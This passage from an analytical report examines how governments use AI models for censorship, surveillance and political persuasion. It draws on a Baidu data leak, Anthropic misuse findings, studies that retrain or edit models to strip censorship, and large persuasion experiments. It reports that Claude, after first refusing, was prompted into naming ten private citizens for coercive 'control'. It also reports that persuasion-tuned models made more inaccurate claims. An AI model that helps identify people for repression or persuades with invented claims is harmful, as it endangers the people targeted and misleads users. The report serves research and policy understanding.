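Job advertisements are better evidence than brochures of what censorship software can do, since a company has little reason to hire people to do work its software can handle. Employers wanted reviewers who had "political acumen" and could spot subjects about to become popular online. They also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the censorship in China but that people must still judge satire, coded speech and changes in what the party will tolerate, though they expect the need for people to shrink.

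A 2025 leak showed what the instructions to such a model can look like. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. According to Global Voices, the collection held 133,000 items. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small part of it. Each item paired an article, usually from 2024, with the same instruction, which told a language model to act as a careful "data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. When the researchers pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, it returned a category in a format that other software could read.

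The instruction gave the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", and examples in the data ranged from a doctor jailed for false diagnoses to advice for families of people whom the Shanghai police had detained without charge. But the categories also covered sport and culture. The model sorted articles by subject without judging whether they were true. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had built the dataset or whether a regulator had chosen the categories.

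The leak shows that somebody was preparing to automate the first step of opinion monitoring, which is deciding what an official should look at. It is not evidence that anyone was using a language model to read private messages, since news outlets and bloggers had published these articles, and it doesn't show that the model deleted anything.

Censors block private messages, though not necessarily with a language model. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result, which a keyword list could have produced.

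### Police and spies who used Claude

The most direct evidence of use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic can see what customers ask its model, Claude, to do, but has to infer who they are. It found a Chinese city's cyber police unit using Claude to run a system that monitored online opinion, searched a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on sensitive incidents. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) mentions an earlier case, in which OpenAI reported that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

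Another Chinese operation, probably a contractor with government clients, had Claude score news and social media items for political sensitivity and rewrite them in official language, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", for example. The operation processed about 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day. One person could read that many in a morning, so Claude mostly saved labour in translating, analysing and writing.

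Language models saved more labour in other cases. Anthropic says that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a unit linked to the security services used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch.

These cases don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic sees only its own customers and a Chinese police force would be more likely to use a Chinese model. Most of the cases are surveillance rather than censorship, since the operators wanted to know who was speaking and didn't control the foreign platforms where many of the targets wrote. But a domestic platform could use the kind of sensitivity scores found in these operators' reports to choose which posts to delete.

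### Code words and encrypted messages

Law argues that repression makes censorship software worse. Frightened people say less, or use puns and words that sound like banned ones, so developers have few examples of dissent to train the software on. Posts from foreign platforms help only partly, because people there write about Chinese politics differently. He therefore advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so they don't supply censors with examples of coded language.

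A shortage of examples of a new code word probably matters less for a language model than for an older classifier. A reviewer who has worked out what the word means can explain it in the instructions, and the model can apply the explanation to every later post. Somebody still has to notice the code word first. In 2022, protesters against China's COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which no list of forbidden slogans would have covered. Software can learn to recognise photographs of blank sheets, but by then many people will have seen them.

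End-to-end encryption is a firmer barrier. Only the devices of the people in a conversation can decode the messages, so the company that carries them has no readable text to give a classifier. Encryption doesn't help if somebody in the conversation passes the messages on. Anthropic found a Chinese operation analysing text from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria, although WhatsApp encrypts its messages. Malicious software on a phone or computer can also copy what the owner reads and types.

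Using encryption can also attract attention. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform flags people who use encryption or a VPN. The state may be unable to read their messages, but it can use the flags to decide whom to investigate in other ways.

### Deciding whom to punish

Censors have to judge a text as well as read it, and they can misjudge it. Tsarist censors read Marx's *Capital* and approved it in 1872, expecting few Russians to understand it. China's reviewers have a similar problem when they have to predict which jokes the party will object to next. A language model that reads a billion messages has to make the same prediction for each one.

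How much a wrong guess hurts the government depends on what it does next. If software deletes a harmless joke, the sender is annoyed and the government loses little. If police question the sender, they spend hours on the case and may make an enemy. In the example above, acting on every flag would mean deleting almost 20,000 harmless posts per million. A censor might accept that, but no police force could interview that many people. Deleting too much can also hurt the government, because people who cannot complain on WeChat may move to encrypted apps or talk in person, where officials learn less about what is bothering them.

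The Iranian unit narrowed 155,216 tweets down to 39 accounts, but someone still had to watch those accounts. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. We would expect this if the number of people a government can follow, arrest or intimidate still depends mainly on its police.

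Models are starting to help with these decisions too. Anthropic describes a Chinese police academy student who asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control". The measures included stopping people from submitting petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. Officers would still have had to carry out these measures.

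### Why any capable model will do

A government that has people's messages can classify them with any model good enough for the task, whichever chatbot the public prefers. It doesn't need influence over the developer, the training text or the service that people use, as it would to shape what a chatbot tells the public. The Chinese police in Anthropic's cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, American models that Anthropic does not offer in China and that were not its most powerful.

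A developer can ban such customers, but only from its own service. Anthropic banned every account it linked to these operations. Klein told Axios that some of the people Anthropic blocks move to open-source models, which they can run themselves. Mali's platform already runs on local models in government buildings, so banning the consultant who designed it did not shut it down.

Obtaining people's messages can be harder for a government than obtaining a language model. It needs online platforms and telephone companies to cooperate, or a way to spy on them, and the law may limit its access. Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain surveillance records. The consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement, and it can produce a dossier on any telephone number without requiring a warrant.

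## Can users get around a controlled model, and what does control cost the government?

People can't choose which language model a censor uses to read their messages, but they have some choice of chatbot. If a controlled chatbot doesn't give them a good answer, they can use a foreign one, look elsewhere, reword the question, or run a retrained version of the model. Each of these works for some people, but only if they suspect that the first answer left something out.

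### Who uses foreign chatbots

ChatGPT users in China are hard to count because admitting to using it means admitting to getting past the firewall. VPN use gives a rough idea of how many there could be. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, an article for the magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson (2026) analysed leaked reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the total. They estimate that at least 100,000 people a day, or 0.4% of the region's population, used a VPN to reach blocked services, and that the true share was a low single-digit percentage.

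Xinjiang is a poor sample, since the authorities there have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones. But Batke and Edelson point out that even double or triple the rate found there would still be below 10%. Earlier national estimates ranged from 3% to 30%. Many people with a VPN presumably want it for something other than a chatbot, though a few people without one may reach foreign models through go-betweens.

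Chinese chatbots, by contrast, are widely used. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89% of online adults surveyed in China had used AI tools in the past year, most often Doubao and DeepSeek.

Specialists are more willing to get around a block. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) searched scientific papers posted online before publication for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where its developer, OpenAI, restricted access, including China and Russia. Scientists who have to publish in English had an unusually good reason to want ChatGPT. This was before any major legal alternative was widely available in China, so some scientists there may since have switched to one.

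In Russia, the main obstacle has been OpenAI's own restriction, since the government has not imposed a general ban on foreign chatbots. Estimates of how many people get around it vary widely. They come from a poll of 1,600 adults reported by the state news agency TASS in September 2025, a survey of internet users by the pollster VCIOM that TASS reported in December, and figures from the mobile operator Beeline, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026).

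| Share using each service | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Yandex's AI | GigaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of adults, September 2025 | 27% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| VCIOM survey, December 2025 | 38% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Beeline data, early 2026 | 7% | 29% | 67% | not given |

ChatGPT is unlikely to have lost most of its Russian users in a few months. Beeline's data imply that only one Russian in nine used AI at all, while 51% of adults in the September poll said they had used it in the past year, so Beeline evidently missed a lot of use. It probably missed ChatGPT most, because a VPN hides from the operator which sites a customer visits. A VPN can also distort web traffic estimates by making a Russian user appear to be in another country. This may partly explain why Nasha Niva, citing such estimates from January 2026, describes Western chatbots as almost absent from Russia.

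Russian users seem to be moving towards domestic products. Yandex said in November 2025 that the share of go-between chatbots offering access to foreign models had halved in six months, according to www1.ru's *Russians are massively switching to domestic neural networks* (2025). Yandex has an interest in saying so, but a survey by the research firm NAFI also found that Russians who use AI at work most often choose Yandex's Alisa AI, according to CNews' *62% россиян, использующих ИИ в работе, применяют его практически во всех рабочих* (2026).

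A foreign chatbot can also repeat the official account. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked a model from the American company Nvidia whether the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was true. The probability of a "yes" was 3% in English and 6% in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but 91% when the same Chinese words were written in the simplified characters used in mainland China. A mainland user who got past the firewall to ask this model would most likely have received Beijing's answer.

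### Looking elsewhere, or not looking

Russians have kept using Telegram, a messaging app with many news channels, despite government attempts to block it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026) cites a Levada Centre poll in which 49% of Russians said they read Telegram news channels at least weekly in March 2026, down only four points in a year, although up to 80% of attempts to connect were failing. Meduza (2026) reports that the app still had 75.7 million monthly users in Russia in June, compared with 86.2 million for the domestic messenger Max. Telegram also carries plenty of pro-government news, so these figures overstate how many people use it to find alternatives to the official account. Still, Russians who doubt what a chatbot said about the war can check it on an app they already know.

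Users in China may have no reason to check what a model tells them. Human Rights in China reports that when a video about the 1989 protests went viral in May 2026, many young Chinese were surprised to learn that the movement had been nationwide. Anyone who had never heard of protests in other cities would not have known to search for them. Similarly, few of the Beijing students who got a free VPN read foreign news until someone paid them to.

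When a chatbot refuses a request, the user at least knows that it is withholding something, and can often get around the refusal easily. Liu and colleagues reworded requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English, and got answers to 74.5% of them. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

Refusal is therefore what Roberts calls friction. A determined user, such as an activist who needs a leaflet, will keep trying, but someone who is only curious about a strike will probably accept the first refusal and ask about something else. Persistence can also be risky in China, because the service may suspend the user's account. Rewording helps only against refusals, because a user who gets a fluent, slanted answer has no reason to ask again.

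### What remained after retraining

In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as *R1 1776*. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics that the model censored, and Perplexity trained it further on factual answers to questions about them. Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and called it fully uncensored.

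Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for topics that models refuse to discuss, without relying on a fixed list of questions. They tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter model in the same series. At full precision, it refused none of the politically sensitive topics. But companies often store a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version again refused questions on ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

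The retraining seems to have hidden the old behavior without removing it. DeepSeek's own training had a similar effect. Rager and colleagues got the original model to describe the 1989 protests in detail, so it still contained the information it had been trained to withhold. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is neither a "thin detachable mask" nor a permanent part of the model.

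Ko studied a cheaper and more popular method, which edits a model's parameters to suppress refusal in general without adding new facts. The original Qwen model refused to answer about 1989 in 23 of 27 attempts, while the edited version never refused. But it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 77% in traditional characters, 98% in simplified characters and 80% in English. It also kept using official Chinese names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", as if they were ordinary terms.

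Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the study scores answers against Taiwan's constitutional position, which Beijing would dispute. But the comparison between the two versions of Qwen doesn't depend on who is right about Taiwan. Removing refusals left much of the slant, and a user who downloads a model labelled "uncensored" may trust it more than the original. Four sentences of instructions stating Taiwan's position made the edited model agree with it almost every time, and Ko expects that instructions stating the opposite would have worked as well. Such instructions mainly help people who already know what they want the model to say.

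Control can also disappear when somebody uses a Chinese model to train another one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. According to DeepSeek's model, there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while according to CTGT's, the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities". The comparison covered only one pair of models, and the company that ran it sells customised models.

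Rager and colleagues found the opposite result in another model. Meta's Llama 3.3 answered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, but the version DeepSeek had trained for reasoning refused to answer them. Whether the control carries over may depend on whether the training answers touch on politics, and CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning.

Retrained models help people outside China more than people inside it. Small models run on a home computer (Ko used a single graphics card), but the full R1 needs far more powerful hardware. A user in China would also have to get past the firewall to reach Hugging Face, where developers share most retrained models. Anyone who can do that could use a foreign chatbot instead.

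### Complaints the government no longer hears

Liu and colleagues argue that when a model refuses to help with harmless criticism, the government loses the information that makes such criticism worth tolerating. The developer has little reason to prevent this, because it loses nothing when the government doesn't hear about a corrupt mayor. China's limit on refusing harmless questions gives developers a reason to answer them, but only on topics the regulator's test questions cover.

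The government loses less information than it might seem, because a person whose chatbot won't help with a complaint can still write it alone, and the company has a record of the request. In principle, officials could learn more from these records than from public posts, because people ask a chatbot things they would never publish. But officials would have to collect and read the records, and people stop raising a subject once they learn it is forbidden. Similarly, *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, says that Russia's wider internet controls encourage self-censorship and apathy, which will probably make protests harder for anyone to predict.

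### Trust, customers and quality

Visible censorship also makes a model harder to sell abroad. CTGT's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that banks and other regulated firms were "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese open-weight models, partly because they feared slanted answers on topics such as risk in the Chinese property market. His company sells an alternative, and some of the reluctance comes from unproven fears of hidden security flaws. The American coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building a product on Kimi, a Chinese model.

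But Cursor did build on it, and so have many other developers. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by the end of July 2025, and developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. One person or program can download a model many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users. Still, these figures suggest that political control has not put most developers off, perhaps because few of them are building products that deal with censored topics such as Tiananmen Square.

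Political training can worsen a model's answers to practical questions that touch on politics. In a test described by eWeek, Perplexity asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial forecast, while the retrained version discussed possible Chinese retaliation against American companies. *Six misconceptions about large language models* adds that R1 may stop reasoning step by step once part of a question is sensitive. In Ko's tests, the original Qwen used simplified characters to answer about half of the questions written in traditional characters, which would irritate a customer in Taiwan.

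An early comparison found a similar pattern. When Yu asked in 2024 whether China has the rule of law, the version of Alibaba's model on a Chinese platform followed the official line but produced nonsensical phrases such as "the rule of Frosty". However, on questions that did not trigger censorship, the best Chinese models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT.

Political control seems to do little harm to a model's abilities outside politics. R1 and Perplexity's retrained version scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three of four standard tests, and about a point apart on the fourth, a mathematics competition. Removing the control therefore gained almost nothing, though the political training may have done earlier damage that retraining did not repair. Chinese models have also remained competitive. In the financial-reasoning tests that Albergotti describes, CTGT's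 model scored far below the Kimi models and also below Inkling, the largest American open-source model.

Compliance takes staff and time as well. Yu reports that DeepSeek had twenty people writing safety test cases. The rules also require registration and weekly keyword updates. A large company can handle this work more easily than a new one, but the number of registered services has still multiplied.

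### Does a good domestic assistant make evasion pointless?

One could argue that these workarounds hardly matter, because people with a good, free domestic assistant have little reason to look for another. According to official figures reported by China Innovation Watch, the number of people using generative AI in China rose by 353 million in 2025, reaching 42.8% of the population, and 76% of them mainly use it to answer questions. Only 24% of the Chinese AI users in the S&P survey paid for any AI tool. For someone who wants help with a recipe or a child's homework, a VPN would add expense and risk for no obvious benefit.

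This is probably true of most people most of the time, but it overstates the domestic assistant's role. India and South Korea also have domestic AI tools, yet ChatGPT and Gemini are the two most popular services in both countries. Chinese companies had a huge market without competition from either. In Russia, where the barriers are weaker, many people kept using ChatGPT even though domestic products were available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Russian projects such as GigaChat as niche products.

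A good substitute also leaves some demand unmet. For a few weeks around June 2023, WhatsApp suddenly became much easier to reach from Xinjiang, for reasons Batke and Edelson could not establish. The number of people using it there rose by several orders of magnitude, although WeChat was free and nearly everyone they knew in China already used it. At its peak, WhatsApp made up only about 0.1% of all traffic.

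The argument also depends on domestic assistants keeping up with foreign ones. If Chinese models fell well behind at programming or English, people might get a VPN for work, as Instagram users did to keep using the app. They could then also ask an uncontrolled chatbot about protests.

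## Is a conversation with AI more persuasive than older media?

Even if a government keeps people using a chatbot it controls, the chatbot may not persuade them. To test whether a chatbot can change opinions, researchers tell a model to argue for a position, let people chat with it, and compare their views before and after. A model instructed this way pushes much harder than a chatbot that gives a slanted answer to an ordinary question, so the experiments show what a government might gain by deliberately using a chatbot to persuade people, provided they keep talking to it.

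### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, in areas such as immigration, health care and housing.

Participants first rated their agreement with three statements about one issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. On average across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

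Some participants read only a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points and the conversations by about ten.

Nine minutes of conversation also contain far more argument than 200 words, so some of the advantage may come from the extra material rather than the exchange itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but its experiments were smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

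### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models and their instructions, and measured how much each one added.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Pretraining with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Sending the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
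| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The figure for computation is an average over models of very different sizes. Among models with their developers' own post-training, which were mostly commercial, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o seem to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. OpenAI's changes between them increased the effect on opinion by slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

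Developers can also post-train a model specifically to persuade. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one predicted to change it most. This made the open-weight models considerably more persuasive but added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect, perhaps because the versions they wrote were too alike. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

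Personal information helped least, even when the model knew the participant's age, party and political knowledge as well as their own explanation of their view. This fits well with Olejnik's prediction that AI's influence would come more from large volumes of plausible information than from psychological profiling. But the experiments only tested whether knowing a person helps a model argue for a fixed position, and did not test telling a loyal citizen one thing and a doubter another.

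The researchers estimated how persuasive the best combination could be by using a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose features predicted the largest effect. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims in each, of which 29.7% (six or seven claims) were inaccurate. In the average conversation they made fewer than six, of which 16% (about one claim) were inaccurate.

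### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for a language model. Some told it to use well-known techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. It was less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader first listens at length, than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

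The successful instructions produced more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Across all the versions the researchers tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by making models reply more slowly and briefly. The models normally replied almost at once with about 294 words. The researchers limited them to about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half, roughly matching champion debaters in the same experiments. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted models were no more persuasive than the debaters after coaching.

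Short messages contain less of everything, so this doesn't prove that the claims mattered. But participants' ratings also suggest that they did. Participants thought the slowed models' arguments were much weaker and felt they had learned much less, while their sense that the model understood them fell only about half as much. It is still unclear why more claims would persuade better. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

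Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to seven newer models and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Across their conversations, opinion change was strongly associated with suggestions for concrete action but had no significant association with named sources or numbers. This may partly be because models propose next steps once a person has started to agree. A government could not assume that instructions that worked on one model would work on its successor, so it would have to test them on people again for each new model.

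When a model makes more claims, they also tend to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand of Cornell University, who helped run the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

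However, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this with the largest Llama model, and it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that, across the experiments, conversations with the same number of claims were no more persuasive when more of them were false.

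One explanation is that people in a conversation cannot tell which claims are false. In the experiments with debaters, true and false claims had about the same association with opinion change. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a persuader gains nothing by replacing truths with lies, and needs lies only when it runs out of useful truths. A government could often avoid lying by choosing which facts to mention. It would need lies sooner on a subject where its record is poor, such as a famine or a lost war.

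### Candidates in three countries

Most of these issues were policies on which people may not have had firm opinions. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tried the harder task of changing people's views of candidates during real election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

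Waldron reports the effects on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, on a 100-point scale:

- In the United States, the model for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.
- In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), before their national elections in 2025, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

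About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland said their voting intention had changed, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The study did not measure how participants voted.

Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in a smaller experiment, where 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and the effects reached double digits. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigning works better on single issues than in a general election. The effect in the American presidential race may have been small because nearly everyone had formed an opinion of Trump years before. But Canadians and Poles also had parties to guide them, so familiarity is at best part of the explanation.

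In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although all were told to stick to facts. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. The experiments used models including GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

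### Campaign videos, debaters and canvassers

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political videos in a single experiment in August 2025. Some American participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the question with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment instead.

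In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with several kinds of human persuader. Both wrote to strangers in a chat window, and participants were not told which they were talking to. The models moved opinion by about 13 points. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. Nineteen professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved it by 6.9 points, and ordinary people by 4.7.

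After the first round, 43 of the debaters returned for two coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They wrote more and made about 50% more claims, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | AI conversation | Human persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on UK policies, points out of 100 | about 13 | 6.9 (canvassers, in writing) | Hackenburg and colleagues |
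| Support for in-state fees, percentage points | 20.3 | 13.5 (video) | Chen and colleagues |
| Opposition to a higher minimum wage, percentage points | 13.6 | 5.9 (video, earlier experiment) | Chen and colleagues |
| Opposing voters' view of Harris, points out of 100 | 3.9 | about 1 (advertisements, 2016 and 2020) | Waldron |

Figures can be compared within a row but not always across rows, because two rows show movement along a scale and two show the share of people who took a side. The last two rows are weaker comparisons because their human figures come from different people in different years.

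The conditions suited AI in some ways. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and read expressions. The debaters could not copy and paste in the chat window, so they had to type each argument from scratch. The experiments do not show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a good canvasser in person or a trusted friend.

The video's large effect suggests that all of these numbers may overstate what would happen outside an experiment. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate for political advertising in general, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Opinions about college fees are easier to change than votes, but much of the gap between 13.5 points and less than one probably comes from paying people to watch and then asking them immediately. The same conditions helped the chatbots,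 which were about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the videos in these experiments. If that ratio also held in a real campaign, a conversation would move the vote by at most about two percentage points among the people who had one. No experiment has yet shown whether the ratio holds there.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, can be roughly compared with the older studies of radio and television because the models argued only with people who disagreed with them. The models persuaded between 17% and 26% of a policy's opponents to support it, and between 8% and 12% of supporters to stop supporting it, not counting people who would have changed their minds without the conversation. These figures are close to persuasion rates, which were about 10% for five weeks of Nazi radio and 12% for Fox News. However, the broadcast figures are for changed votes, while the chatbot figures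 are for survey answers given a few minutes after the conversation.

### Signatures and donations

Getting people to act is a stricter test of persuasion than changing the opinions they report. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. The study counted participants as having signed only if they completed a separate page by entering their name and email address and accepting updates from the organisation.

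In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, those who had a conversation about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group that chatted about something non-political. In the second, with 9,950 people and new instructions, the difference was 19.7 points. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that these effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, though the studies differed greatly.

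The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between their effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05, or practically none. In the second, which had eight sets of instructions, it was 0.18, which was also not significant. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The best way to get signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points, was to let the model mix techniques, such as asking people to commit step by step or to imagine regretting doing nothing.

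With only fifteen and eight data points, the correlations could have missed a moderate relationship. All eight sets of instructions in the second experiment also worked fairly well, so signing varied little between them. But the two effects also appeared in different people, with opinions changing mainly among those who had not supported the petition and signing rising mainly among those who already had.

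Getting existing supporters to act may therefore be a different task for a government than winning over its critics, and one where facts are less useful. A government might want supporters to join an organisation, report a neighbour or attend a rally. These are all more demanding than signing something online, and the study did not test anything as demanding. It also did not test whether a chatbot could talk people out of signing, which would interest a government that fears collective action more than it wants displays of loyalty.

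AI also did better than professionals at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a fundraising firm ask them to donate it to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. In this case the model did rely on information, but it was about what a small donation could achieve rather than the problem in general.

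### A month later, and ten months later

Part of the effect on opinions lasts for weeks. In the first of the large UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to a model or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The researchers also gave people another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people donated.

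These results suggest that an initial shift of ten points would shrink to three or four points after a month, and to one or two by the following year. An effect that lasts this long is evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a government that wanted lasting loyalty would have to repeat the conversation, and none of these studies tested whether repeated conversations on one subject increase the first effect, only maintain it, or start to annoy people.

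### Warnings and foreign labels

A chatbot persuades people less when they know it may be trying to influence them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants, before they talked to a model about politics, that such models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut opinion change by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

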